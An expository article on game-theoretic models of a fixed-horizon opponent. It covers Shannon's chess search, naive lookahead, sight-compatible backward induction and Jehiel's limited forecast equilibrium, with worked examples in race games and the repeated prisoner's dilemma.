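# Modelling an opponent as a planner with a fixed horizon in repeated and dynamic games

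## What a fixed-horizon opponent is

In game theory, a fixed-horizon opponent is a player who looks a set number of moves ahead, roughly estimates the value of whatever lies beyond, makes the move that looks best, and repeats the process at the next turn. The method goes back to early proposals for chess programs, and economists and psychologists have since used it to model people in games too long to think through to the end. Standard game theory instead assumes that players reason back from the last move, however far away it is.

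### Trees, repetition and backward induction

A game tree is a diagram of every way a game can go. Each branching point is a position where a player must move, each branch is a possible move, and each end point gives every player's payoff. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, uses a tree with two decisions. Player A can stop, which gives A 1 and B nothing, or continue. If A continues, B can stop, which gives A nothing and B 3, or continue, which gives them 2 each.

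Backward induction solves a tree like this from the end. B would stop if given the chance, because 3 is more than 2. A can work this out, so A expects to get nothing by continuing and stops at once for a payoff of 1. Both players end up worse off than if both had continued, but neither has made a mistake by the standard of the theory.

A strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every position in which the player might have to choose. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are best replies to one another from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This condition rules out empty threats. Suppose someone is considering opening a shop beside an existing one, and the existing shop's owner threatens a price war that would hurt both. If the threat works, the owner never has to carry it out. Once the new shop has opened, though, the owner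 does better by sharing the customers, so the price war is not a best reply at that point, and in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the new shop opens. In a finite game where all players can see all earlier moves, backward induction always finds such an equilibrium.

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game over multiple rounds. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Rubinstein's version, two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. In any single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Repetition changes the problem because a choice made now can affect what the other player does later, so it matters how far ahead a player looks.

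### Chess and the limits of calculation

Chess is a finite game, so backward induction can solve it in principle. Shannon (1950) estimated the computation required in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 continuations, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine examining one of these per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

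To get round this, Shannon proposed that the program consider every line of play to a fixed depth and score the resulting positions with an approximate formula. His example formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement, and takes the difference between the two sides. The program then works backwards from these scores as if they were final results, on the assumption that its own side picks the highest score and the opponent the lowest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Shannon called this a "type A" strategy and acknowledged its weaknesses, but the models described here descend from it.

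The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), made the idea part of a broader programme, later called bounded rationality. He wanted to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with reasoning that real organisms have the information and computing power to carry out. In one of his examples, a chess player at move 20 looks for a clearly won position around move 30, then checks whether the opponent can prevent it. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of the about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves. His player searches selectively, whereas the fixed-horizon model, like Shannon's type A program, examines every continuation up to a fixed depth.

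### Horizon, frontier value and expected moves

A fixed-horizon planner has three parts: a horizon, a frontier value, and an assumption about the moves in between.

The horizon, written k, is the number of moves the planner considers, counting the present one. With k = 1 she weighs only the immediate result of her own move, and with k = 2 she also considers the reply. In a game where both players move at once, k counts rounds. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018) count the same way in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, and point out that a horizon of one is ordinary short-sighted play and a horizon that covers the whole remaining game is full backward induction. Other authors count differently. For example, Shannon's "two-move" strategy looks at two moves by each side, so it has k = 4 here.

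The frontier value is the estimate that the planner gives to positions at the edge of her horizon. In chess it does all the work, since payoffs come only at the end. In many economic games payoffs arrive along the way, and the planner adds them up. If u₁ is the payoff from the present move, u₂ the payoff from the next, and so on, she chooses the plan with the largest value of

u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + … + δᵏ⁻¹uₖ + δᵏv(s)

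where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, s is the position that the plan reaches after k moves, and v(s) is its frontier value. Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, gives households an objective of this form (he starts counting periods at zero). They plan their spending for a limited time and put a value on the wealth they expect to have left at the end of it.

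Models differ in where they get v. Shannon wrote his by hand from the maxims of good players. Mantovani (2012), in *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*, derives it from the final payoffs still reachable from a position, for instance by averaging them. Woodford's households learn theirs by moving their old estimate, each period, part of the way towards a new one from their latest plan. The crudest choice is to count everything beyond the horizon as zero.

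The choice of frontier value matters because a good one can substitute for a long horizon. Shannon's example was Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, in which a simple calculation shows exactly which positions are lost. A player who knows the calculation needs to look only one move ahead to play perfectly. Woodford makes the converse point that looking ahead improves the play of chess and go programs because they rate positions by a limited set of features and their estimates are never exactly right. In *Policy Options at the Zero Lower Bound When Foresight is Limited*, Woodford and Xie (2019) measure the trade-off by simulating an economic crisis under a central bank committed to a target path for prices. They compare people who learned their frontier values under that rule with people who learned them under an older rule and have only heard the new one announced. The difference in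 outcomes is minimal when people plan five years ahead or more, but considerable when they plan only a few quarters ahead.

A horizon can also end at a position that the formula misjudges. Shannon warned that counting pieces makes sense only in quiet positions. A planner with k = 1 who uses her queen to capture a defended queen believes she is a queen ahead, although her opponent will recapture on the next move.

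The third part is the planner's assumption about what she and her opponent will do between the present move and the frontier. In the simplest version, naive lookahead, she solves the visible part of the game by backward induction, treats frontier values as final payoffs, and ignores that whoever moves later will see further by then. Some other versions give her correct forecasts of the opponent's moves.

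In all of these models, the opponent reasons exactly up to her horizon and roughly beyond it. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) describes this family of models in much the same terms and proposes an alternative in which accuracy can also differ between things that are equally near. That seems closer to how people think. Modellers simplify the horizon to a single number because it is easy to work with.

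### The rolling horizon

After each move the window shifts forward, and the player plans again with the same k. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) formalizes this for a class of games that never end. Each player picks a horizon before play begins and keeps it fixed and secret. At each stage, the player solves a game of that length but carries out only the first step of the solution.

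Each new plan looks one move further into the game than the previous plan, so the two may conflict. Kroer and Sandholm (2019), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore call the play that the planner imagines "hypothetical", to distinguish it from what she does when she reaches that point.

*Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel, 2003) gives an example with one player. At her first decision, she can go down, gain 1 and finish, or go up, gain nothing and continue. At the second, she gains 2 by going up and nothing by going down. At the third and last, she chooses between losing ½ and losing 1 if she went up at the second decision, or between gaining 2 and losing 1 if she went down.

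Suppose this player has k = 2 and counts everything beyond her horizon as zero. At the start, her best visible path is up and then up again, worth 0 + 2 = 2, so she goes up. She can now see the third decision. Going up again would bring a total of 2 − ½ = 1½, while going down would bring 0 + 2 = 2, so she abandons her plan after one move and goes down. The change does her no harm here, since 2 is the most that anyone can get from this tree. But Rubinstein points out that a planner may just as well walk into a trap that she couldn't see at the start.

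### The race to 10

A counting game shows the effect of the horizon more clearly. Two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a total that starts at 0. Whoever brings the total to 10 wins, and neither player may go past 10.

Backward induction solves the game. A player who faces 7 must leave 8 or 9, and the opponent then wins at once, so 7 is a good total to leave. A player who faces 4 must leave 5 or 6, and from either the opponent can leave 7. The same argument applies to 1. The totals to leave are therefore 1, 4 and 7, and the first player can win by adding 1 at the start and then leaving 4 and 7.

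Suppose a planner uses naive lookahead. She gives every unfinished position the same frontier value, ranks a win above that value and a loss below it, and chooses at random when two moves look equally good. How far ahead must she look to find the right move?

From 8 she needs only k = 1, because adding 2 wins on the spot.

From 6 the right move is to add 1 and leave 7. With k = 1 she sees two unfinished positions, 7 and 8, and has no reason to prefer either. With k = 2 she sees that her opponent can reach 10 in one move from 8 but not from 7, so she leaves 7.

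From 5 the right move is to add 2, again leaving 7. If she looks only two moves ahead, she can't tell 6 from 7, because the opponent can't win immediately from either. With k = 3 she adds 2, because she sees that from 7 he must go to 8 or 9, and that she can then reach 10. If she leaves 6 instead, he can leave 7, and the game is still undecided after the three moves she can see.

| Total she faces | Right move | Horizon needed | What she sees at that horizon |
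|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | add 2, reach 10 | 1 | she wins at once |
| 6 | add 1, leave 7 | 2 | adding 2 lets the opponent win on his next move |
| 5 | add 2, leave 7 | 3 | she can force a win on her second move |
| 3 | add 1, leave 4 | 4 | adding 2 lets the opponent force a win on his second move |
| 2 | add 2, leave 4 | 5 | she can force a win on her third move |
| 0 | add 1, leave 1 | 6 | adding 2 lets the opponent force a win on his third move |

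At 9 the only legal move wins, and at 7, 4 and 1 there is no right move. Each odd horizon in the table ends on the planner's own move, and she finds the right move because she can see herself winning. When the horizon is even, it ends on her opponent's move, and she can see only that the other option loses. At 0 with k = 6, for example, the correct move looks undecided to her.

These numbers depend on the frontier value. Mantovani, who used a longer race in a laboratory experiment, argues that the choice of frontier value makes no difference in such a game, because every position at a given stage leaves the same two results open. That is a fair reason to value unfinished positions equally if the estimate depends only on which results are still possible, but it does not hold for every reasonable estimate. Suppose the planner instead assumes that both sides add 1 or 2 at random beyond her horizon.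 From 6, she then gives her opponent a 1 in 4 chance of winning if she leaves 7 and a 1 in 2 chance if she leaves 8, so she leaves 7 even with a horizon of one. The same calculation gives the right move at every other total in the table, though the difference at 0 is small, with the opponent's chance at about 47 per cent after she adds 1 and 54 per cent after she adds 2. A player with k = 1 and this frontier value would be indistinguishable from a perfect one.

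### What a short horizon is not

Several other limitations can produce behaviour that looks like a short horizon. The opening move of the race separates some of them, because a planner with k = 2 and equal frontier values can only choose at random there.

A player who discounts heavily still counts distant payoffs, but gives them less weight the later they come. At any positive discount factor, she values a distant win more than a distant loss, so she adds 1 at the start, as a perfect player would. In a game for money, a player might choose between taking 1 now, which ends the game, and waiting for a prize of 10 on the third move. A player who halves the value of a payoff for every move of delay values the prize at 2.5 and waits. A planner with k = 2 who counts everything beyond her horizon as zero takes the 1. She would still take it if the prize were 1,000, whereas even a player who divides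 by ten for every move of delay would then wait.

Level-k reasoning, which uses the letter k only by coincidence, limits how many times one player reasons about another's reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the opponent, often at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Players at any level may still see the whole game tree. In the race, even a level-1 player adds 1 at the start, because leaving the total at 1, then 4, then 7 is certain to beat a random opponent, while adding 2 would give the opponent a chance to win. Mantovani relied on this property when he chose a race game to tell the two theories apart.

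Players in the race don't need to remember past moves, because the running total contains everything that matters. A player who forgets each move as soon as it is over but sees six moves ahead plays perfectly. Rubinstein gives an example of the opposite case, a short horizon with a full memory, in which two players take turns to give or refuse. Giving costs the giver 2 and brings the other player 3, refusing brings both nothing, and there is a small chance after each turn that the game ends. Both players have k = 3 and follow the rule "give, unless somebody has ever refused". If nobody has refused, the player to move compares two streams of payoffs. Giving now costs her 2, the other player's gift then brings her 3, and she plans to refuse on the move after that, for a total of 1. Refusing now brings 0, so she gives. On her next turn she makes the same calculation and gives again, so she never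 carries out the planned refusal. If somebody refused fifty turns ago and the other player has just given, these planners refuse. A player who remembers only the last turn cannot tell this history from an unbroken run of gifts and has to treat them alike.

Random error is the hardest of the four to rule out. A player who knows the right move but slips one time in ten will slip as often at 6 as at 0. The planner with k = 2 never goes wrong at 8 or 6 and goes wrong half the time at 5, 3, 2 and 0. But in some theories of error, players make fewer mistakes where mistakes do more harm. The best known is Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium. In the race an early slip does less harm than a late one, because the opponent may slip in turn, so such a player also improves as the total approaches 10. She improves gradually, though, without a sudden drop in her error rate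 from a half to zero. An observer who has seen only a few games could easily confuse her with the planner.

### An unsettled part of the model

Rubinstein tried two ways of building a horizon of K moves into an equilibrium theory. In one, the planner takes her own later choices as given, and in the other, she plans them freely. He thought that both "fall short of capturing the spirit of limited-foresight reasoning". His complaint was about the third part of the planner, her assumption about the moves inside the horizon. She can influence her own later choices, so it is odd to treat them as settled, and it is just as odd for her to know her opponent's plans when she does not know what she will do herself. He wrote that modelling games with limited foresight "remains a great challenge". *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (2015) addresses this challenge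 with players who have beliefs about how much of the game their opponents can see and how those opponents value what they see.

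## What the planner assumes about later moves

Two planners with the same horizon and the same frontier value can still choose different moves, because they may make different predictions about play within the horizon. Each has to predict her opponent's replies and, if she moves again before the frontier, her own later choices.

A small game shows why this matters. The planner can stop, which gives her 1 and her opponent nothing, or continue. If she continues, he can go right, which ends the game and gives her nothing and him 1, or left, which gives her 3 and him 2. After left she has one more move, in which she can gain another 1 and reduce his payoff by 5, or leave both payoffs unchanged. Both players have horizon k = 2 and count everything beyond it as zero.

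At the start, the planner sees only her own move and his reply. If she assumes he will choose whatever looks best within her horizon, she expects him to go left, which gives him 2 rather than 1, so she continues. But when his turn comes, he can also see her last move. Going left would leave him with 2 − 5 = −3, so he goes right and she gets nothing. A planner with the same horizon who knew how he would reply would have stopped and kept her 1.

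Economists and computer scientists have proposed three main rules for what the planner assumes about later moves: naive lookahead, sight-compatible backward induction, and Jehiel's rule that forecasts must be correct.

### Working back from the frontier

Mirrokni and colleagues write the planner's calculation as a recursion, which derives the value of each position from the values of the positions that can follow it. Let Vᵢ(x) be the value of position x to player i, and let rᵢ(x) be any payoff that player i collects at x itself. At the frontier, Vᵢ is simply the estimate of what the position is worth to player i. At any earlier position, the player whose turn it is picks the next position with the highest value to her or him. Call that position y*. Then, for every player i,

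Vᵢ(x) = rᵢ(x) + Vᵢ(y*)

The planner applies this formula to the positions one step before the frontier, then to those two steps before it, and so on back to the present. She then makes the move that leads to the position she values most.

Mirrokni and colleagues distinguish two versions. In their leaf model, r is zero everywhere inside the window and only the frontier counts, as in chess. In their path model, payoffs add up along the way. The two models can lead to different moves. Suppose one route passes through a position worth 5 and ends at one worth 1, while another passes through a position worth 0 and ends at one worth 3. The planner takes the second route under the leaf model, by 3 to 1, and the first under the path model, by 6 to 3.

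The recursion needs a value for every player at every frontier position, so the planner must estimate what each one is worth to her opponent. Chess is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so chess programs reverse the sign of the planner's own estimate. Jehiel points out that a real opponent has no reason to use the same rough formula or look to the same depth. The usual defence is that the method is cautious. If the planner's estimates are close to the truth, a strategy that is right against a perfect opponent secures the value of the game against anybody, though it may miss a chance to punish a weak player. This defence works only in zero-sum games. In other games the planner needs a separate estimate of the opponent's values, and in many economic settings she cannot observe his payoffs.

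### Naive lookahead and sight-compatible backward induction

Under naive lookahead, a planner with horizon k trusts the result of the recursion, so she assumes that the next mover has horizon k − 1, the mover after that has k − 2, and so on. Mirrokni and colleagues explain that she has no alternative within this method, because she cannot search positions for her opponent that she does not search for herself. When he moves, he uses his full horizon and may surprise her, as in the game above. She also underestimates how far ahead she will look when she makes her own later moves.

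Grossi and Turrini (2012), in *Short Sight in Extensive Games*, start from a player's "sight", the finite set of continuations that she can see from a given position. If she sees a continuation, she also sees every step on the way to it, but she need not see equally far along every line. Play then proceeds as follows:

1. The player to move solves the part of the game that she sees by backward induction.
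2. She makes the first move of that solution.
3. The next player does the same with the part that he sees from the new position, and so on until the game ends.

Grossi and Turrini call the result a sight-compatible subgame perfect equilibrium and prove that one always exists. The proof is short, since each visible part is a finite game that backward induction can solve. Later authors use the term sight-compatible backward induction.

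Grossi and Turrini describe the planner as assuming that her opponents see at least as much as she does. When everyone sees exactly k moves ahead, this is equivalent to assuming that opponents see k − 1 moves ahead. An opponent who sees to the edge of the planner's window sees k − 1 moves from his own turn, and the planner cannot take account of anything he sees beyond it. In that case, apart from ties, she chooses the same moves under either assumption. Grossi and Turrini add a more flexible description of what players see and how they judge it. Their players rank positions by an ordered list of properties instead of a numerical score. A chess player might put checkmate first, a draw second and an advantage in pieces third. Each player also knows everyone else's list.

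Grossi and Turrini call their assumption about opponents "conservative—or safe, depending on the circumstances", but it protects the planner only against threats that she can see. In one of their examples, Black has a pawn two squares from becoming a queen and advances it because he is thinking about material. White moves his king forward, Black's only legal move is to promote the pawn, and White then checkmates with a pawn. The mate comes on the fourth move, counting Black's first pawn move, so a player with k = 3 does not see it, however highly he rates White.

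Irregular sight also makes the number k less informative. Liu (2016), in *Preference at First Sight*, adapts the rule to a single decision-maker, Alice, who chooses left or right twice. From best to worst, she ranks the outcomes right-right, left-left, right-left and left-right. If at the start she notices only left-right and right-left, she goes right, then discovers right-right and gets her first choice. If she also notices left-left, she goes left and gets her second choice. She looks two moves ahead in both cases but notices different lines.

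Sight-compatible backward induction cannot represent a planner who believes that her opponent sees less than she does. *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* handles this case by adding beliefs about what other players see.

### Correct forecasts

In *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, Jehiel (1995) proposed a different rule, which he first applied to endless games in which two players take turns. For each move she could make now, the player forecasts everything that would happen up to her horizon, including her own later moves. She picks the move with the best forecast payoff. The forecasts must be correct even for the moves she rejects, so if she had made one of those, events up to the horizon would have gone as she predicted.

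Naive lookahead gives the planner a procedure she can run during play, but this rule does not, because her forecasts depend on how everyone plays, which in turn depends on everyone's forecasts. Jehiel supposes that she has learned her forecasts from experience. A modeller who can see the whole of a finite game can work out what she must have learned by starting at the last decision and working backwards. In the game at the start of this section, the opponent goes right, so the planner must forecast "right" after "continue", and she stops.

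The one-person tree from Jehiel's 2003 article, described earlier, distinguishes the rules more clearly because the planner has only her own moves to predict. She can go down and receive 1 immediately, or go up and receive nothing at that step. If she goes up, she then chooses between going up again for 2 and going down for nothing.

With k = 2, the naive planner goes up intending to go up again, but goes down once she can see the third decision. Economists call such a change of plan "time inconsistency".

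At the second decision, a planner with correct forecasts sees the rest of the tree, so she goes down, as the naive planner did. At the first decision she therefore knows that if she goes up, she will go down next, although she doesn't know why. Going up and then down gives her nothing within her horizon. Beyond it, the third decision would offer a gain of 2 or a loss of 1. Jehiel has her weight the two equally, so the frontier value is (2 − 1)/2 = ½. That is still less than 1, so she goes down at once.

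The naive planner goes up for a bad reason but, by luck, finishes with 2, the most that the tree offers. The planner who correctly predicts her own behaviour finishes with 1, because her forecast, though accurate, stops just short of the payoff that justifies going up.

In *Limited Foresight*, Lilico (2003) changes the numbers so that the naive planner does worse than the planner with correct forecasts. The first decision is the same, and the second again offers 2 for up and nothing for down, but going up at the second now leads to an unavoidable loss of 3. The naive planner goes up at the first decision, sees the loss coming at the second, goes down and finishes with nothing. The planner with correct forecasts again goes down at the first decision and keeps her 1.

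In another of his trees, the player can stop and take 2, or take 1 and carry on. The second decision offers the same choice, and at the third she can only take 2. With k = 2, the naive planner always expects to stop on the next move, so she carries on twice and collects 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Lilico's planner with correct forecasts knows that she would not stop at the second decision, so she takes 2 at the start. Her choice depends on how she breaks a tie, because carrying on also gives her 1 + 1 = 2 within the window. If carrying on pays 0.9 instead of 1, there is no tie, and the naive planner still collects 3.8 against her 2.

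| Tree | Naive lookahead, k = 2 | Correct forecasts, k = 2 | Whole tree visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jehiel's | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lilico's, with a loss of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lilico's, with payments for carrying on | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A planner who correctly forecasts her later moves will not rely on moves she won't make, but she cannot learn from those forecasts whether her later self will have a good reason to change the plan.

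### Can naive plans survive experience?

Jehiel's main argument for his rule is about learning. If the naive planner faces the same tree repeatedly, she will notice that she never goes up at the second decision. He thinks she is unlikely to keep believing in a plan she always abandons, so her behaviour at the first decision should change too. Correct forecasts avoid this problem because experience never contradicts them.

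Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, turned this argument into a theorem about two players who alternate moves forever. Each player begins with a finite list of forecasting rules, which predict what will follow each of her possible moves at each point in time. On her turn she acts on the rule she finds most plausible, but occasionally she slips and may make any move. Afterwards she compares the rules' predictions with what happened, and any rule that predicted wrongly becomes a little less plausible to her. If several rules are equally plausible, she may switch between them. The lists may include rules whose forecasts at one date contradict their forecasts at a later date, but these fit the evidence less well and become less plausible. If the initial lists include every forecasting rule that repeats in a cycle of up to a certain length, the players end up in a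 limited forecast equilibrium with a probability that approaches one as slips become rarer.

Without the slips, a player could keep a false belief about a move she never makes. One isolated slip is enough to expose such a belief. Upsetting a set of fully correct forecasts takes several slips close together, which happens much less often, so correct forecasts predominate in the long run.

This is a good argument against believing in plans that one never carries out, but it may not predict what people will do. A naive planner who plays Jehiel's tree every day earns 2 every day. Once she has learned to forecast herself correctly, she earns 1. Whenever she then goes up by accident, she earns 2 again, but in the model she cannot learn from that. Lilico objects that it is "rather ad hoc" for players to learn perfectly what they do inside the window and yet not remember the payoffs that follow it.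 A player who learned from her results would keep going up. Jehiel suggests in the 2003 article that people who mainly observe their own payoffs probably learn which moves earn more, while people who mainly observe their opponents' behaviour learn to predict it. His rule fits the second situation better.

Lilico also asks why a player who has met the same short game many times should look no further ahead than its last round. Suppose the player repeats a five-round game with k = 3. In round 4 she should be able to see round 1 of the next repetition, and her choice may affect what happens there, in which case the five-round tree no longer describes her problem.

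### Rubinstein's two versions

Jehiel's rule corresponds to Rubinstein's version in which the planner takes her own later moves as given. When she plans them freely instead, Rubinstein still assumes she forecasts her opponent's moves correctly, so she can be wrong only about her own. Free planning is the same as naive lookahead when there is only one player, but the two rules differ when there are two players, because under naive lookahead she may also be wrong about her opponent's moves.

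In the game of giving and refusing described earlier, the outcome depends on which assumption the planner makes. Both players kept giving because each planned, on every turn, to refuse on the third move. A planner who forecasts herself correctly knows that she will give again on that move. She would lose 2, gain 3 and lose 2 again, for a total of −1, which is worse than the 0 from refusing now, so the rule that kept both players giving is no longer an equilibrium. A planner using naive lookahead also refuses. She expects to refuse on the last move within her horizon, so she sees no reason for her opponent to give on the move before, and therefore has no reason to give now.

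In another of Rubinstein's examples, a planner can miss prizes because she treats her own later moves as settled. In every period she either collects a prize or skips it, and the prize grows each time. The game has a small chance of ending after each period. With k = 2, she may alternate between skipping and collecting. When she is about to skip, she expects that skipping now means collecting next time, while collecting now means skipping next time. The next prize is bigger, so she skips. If the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and 16, she collects 20 out of a possible 30.

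Her forecasts are correct only because she acts on them. A planner who chose her own moves freely would collect every prize, and so would one who forecast correctly and expected to collect next time whatever she did now. Jehiel's rule therefore allows two different patterns of play in this example, and a modeller who knows the player's horizon, her payoffs and the rule she follows still can't predict which will occur.

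### Lilico's refinements

Lilico thinks Rubinstein's criticism of free planning is sound when there is more than one player. It is hard to explain how a planner could know her opponent's future moves when the opponent may be wrong about them himself. Lilico would keep free planning mainly for finite one-person problems, and for people who do not realise their foresight is limited.

Lilico defends Jehiel's rule by proving that it leads to exactly the same equilibria as another rule, under which the planner chooses a whole plan up to her horizon but considers only plans that she will not later abandon. In Jehiel's tree, her possible plans are "down", "up then up" and "up then down". She rules out "up then up" because she knows that she would not keep to it, and "down" is the better of the remaining two. So a modeller can describe her as choosing her own future, within limits, and does not have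 to treat her later self as another person. But she has to know which plans she would abandon, and Lilico concedes that this is a lot to know. His tree with payments for carrying on also shows that the plans she rules out may lead to the best results.

He then let the planner consider every plan, but required that she never change her mind in equilibrium. This gives her full control over her future moves, but an equilibrium may not exist. In the tree with payments for carrying on, for example, her best plan at the start is always to carry on once and then stop, and she always abandons it.

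In his final version, the planner plans her first p moves and relies on correct forecasts of what she will do from there to the horizon. p is the largest number for which she never changes her mind. If p is 1, she chooses only the present move and the rule is Jehiel's, so an equilibrium exists whenever Jehiel's rule has one. If p covers the whole horizon, she plans all her moves within it. This version seems closer to ordinary experience than either extreme, since people make firm plans for the near future and only guess at what they will do later. It does not change the first decision in Jehiel's tree, however, because p is 1 there. She would abandon any two-move plan that began by going up for the visible 2.

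Lilico concluded that none of these versions is satisfactory for finite games with several players. He suggested that the lookahead methods of game-playing programs might do better in such games when players have had little chance to learn. He found Jehiel's rule most convincing in games that repeat indefinitely, where players have time to learn what usually follows each move.

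## How a fixed horizon changes play in repeated games

In a repeated game, a fixed-horizon planner takes a later reward or punishment into account only if it falls within her horizon. The example used here is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Both players move at once, so k counts rounds. In the basic case, the planner adds up payoffs without discounting and gives every position at the edge of her horizon the same value.

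### A planner against tit-for-tat

Suppose the planner knows that her opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means he cooperates in the first round and then copies her previous move. With k = 1, she compares 3 for cooperating with 5 for defecting, and defects. He defects in the next round, so she compares 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and defects again. Over ten rounds she collects 5 + 9 = 14.

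With k = 2, she has four possible plans.

| Plan | This round | Next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Cooperate twice | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect twice | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |

She cooperates, intending to defect in the next round. When that round comes, her opponent is again about to cooperate and she faces the same four totals, so she puts off the defection. In an endless game she never defects, although every plan she makes ends with a defection. The players in the game of giving and refusing, described earlier, postponed their refusals in the same way.

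If the planner knows which round is the last, she defects in it, because she has no later round to wait for. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, she cooperates nine times and then defects, which earns her 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, the most that any player can get. A planner who saw all ten rounds from the start would make the same moves.

She also recovers from mistakes. If she defects by accident, her opponent will defect in the next round. If she cooperates in that round, she gets 0 but can plan to get 5 in the round after, whereas defecting in both rounds would get her only 2. She therefore accepts the punishment and restores cooperation, which a planner with k = 1 would never do.

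The result for k = 2 holds in every prisoner's dilemma. If the planner defects now, she gains the lone defector's payoff minus the payoff from mutual cooperation, here 5 − 3 = 2. The punishment comes in a round when she already plans to defect, so she loses the lone defector's payoff minus the payoff from mutual defection, here 5 − 1 = 4. The loss is always larger than the gain because mutual defection always has a lower payoff than mutual cooperation.

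With k = 3, the choice is closer. Her best plan is still to cooperate until the last round and then defect, for 3 + 3 + 5 = 11, but her horizon is now long enough for her to defect, make amends by cooperating, and defect again, for 5 + 0 + 5 = 10. If she discounts future payoffs, the planner with k = 2 cooperates when her discount factor δ is above ½, while the planner with k = 3 needs δ above ⅔. At δ = 0.6, the planner with k = 3 alternates between defecting and making amends, and averages 2.5 a round instead of the 3 she would get from steady cooperation. At that discount factor, endless alternation is worth about 7.8 to her and endless cooperation 7.5, so alternating isn't a mistake by her own standards.

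All this assumes that the planner values every frontier position equally. Suppose instead that she values a position where her opponent is about to cooperate 3 points more than one where the opponent is about to defect. She then cooperates even with k = 1, because defecting gains her only 2 points. Her estimate is also correct, since winning back a tit-for-tat player takes one round in which she gets 0 instead of 3.

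### Late punishments

Tit-for-tat punishes a defection in the next round, but other punishments start later. For example, a customer may discover a supplier's poor workmanship only several deliveries later. If a punishment starts d rounds after a defection, it can deter the planner only if her horizon k is at least d + 1, because k includes the present round. With a shorter horizon, she defects as she would without the punishment, however severe it is.

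Suppose her opponent cooperates for three rounds, then copies the move she made three rounds earlier, so that d = 3. With k = 3, she expects 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 if she defects in all three rounds and 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 if she cooperates now and defects afterwards, so she defects. With k = 4, her horizon includes the round in which he copies her current move. Defecting in all four rounds earns 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16, while cooperating once and then defecting earns 3 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 18, so she cooperates. She makes the same choice every turn and keeps postponing the three defections she has planned. If the game has a known last round, she defects in the final three rounds because the game ends before he can copy those moves.

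An opponent who foresees only the first part of a punishment may still defect. If defecting gained her 2 points but made her lose 1 point in each of the next ten rounds, k would have to be at least 4 for the losses she foresees to outweigh the gain. A prompt, fairly light punishment may therefore deter her when a much heavier one, spread over a long period, does not.

### Two planners who solve the visible rounds

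So far, the planner has known her opponent's rule. Suppose now that both players use naive lookahead, each solving the visible k rounds by backward induction. Neither player's choice in the last visible round affects any later round they can see, so both expect to defect there. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they expect to defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present. Both players therefore defect in every round, however many rounds they look ahead.

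*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and notes that defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed.

The two planners treat an endless game as a series of finite games and defect in each one. Players who consider the whole future can do better. If each threatens to defect forever after a single defection, cooperation is an equilibrium at any discount factor of at least ½. Lengthening a naive planner's horizon never produces this result, because she still treats the last round within it as the end of the game.

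She also defects against tit-for-tat itself, because she never considers that her opponent might respond to her moves. With k = 2, she gets 1 in nearly every round, while a planner with the same horizon who predicts his replies correctly gets 3.

People in experiments often cooperate in the early rounds and defect more towards the end, which does not fit two naive planners. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* explains this pattern without limiting players' foresight, by comparing the minimal payoffs they risk by cooperating and by defecting. The minimal payoffs from cooperation are high when many rounds remain, but fall below those from defection near the end.

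A different frontier value can also let naive planners cooperate. If both believe that finishing the last visible round in mutual cooperation is worth more than 2 extra points, each prefers to cooperate in that round if the other does. But each still prefers to defect if the other defects, so backward induction no longer gives a single answer.

### Correct forecasts when players take turns

Jehiel's limited forecast equilibrium requires correct forecasts instead of naive lookahead. In his 1995 model, players alternate moves, and each move stays in force until the same player moves again, so it affects payoffs in two successive periods. Player i forecasts the nᵢ moves that follow her own, so her horizon is k = nᵢ + 1.

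Jehiel states the definition in three parts:

1. A forecast fᵢᵗ lists, for each move aᵢ that player i could make at time t, the next nᵢ moves that she expects.
2. A strategy is justified by these forecasts if she always chooses the aᵢ with the highest average payoff over the sequence aⱼ, aᵢ, fᵢᵗ(aᵢ), where aⱼ is her opponent's last move.
3. The forecasts are consistent with the two strategies if, after every history and for every aᵢ, fᵢᵗ(aᵢ) matches the first nᵢ moves that would really follow.

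A pair of strategies justified by consistent forecasts is an (n₁, n₂)-solution, his formal name for the equilibrium.

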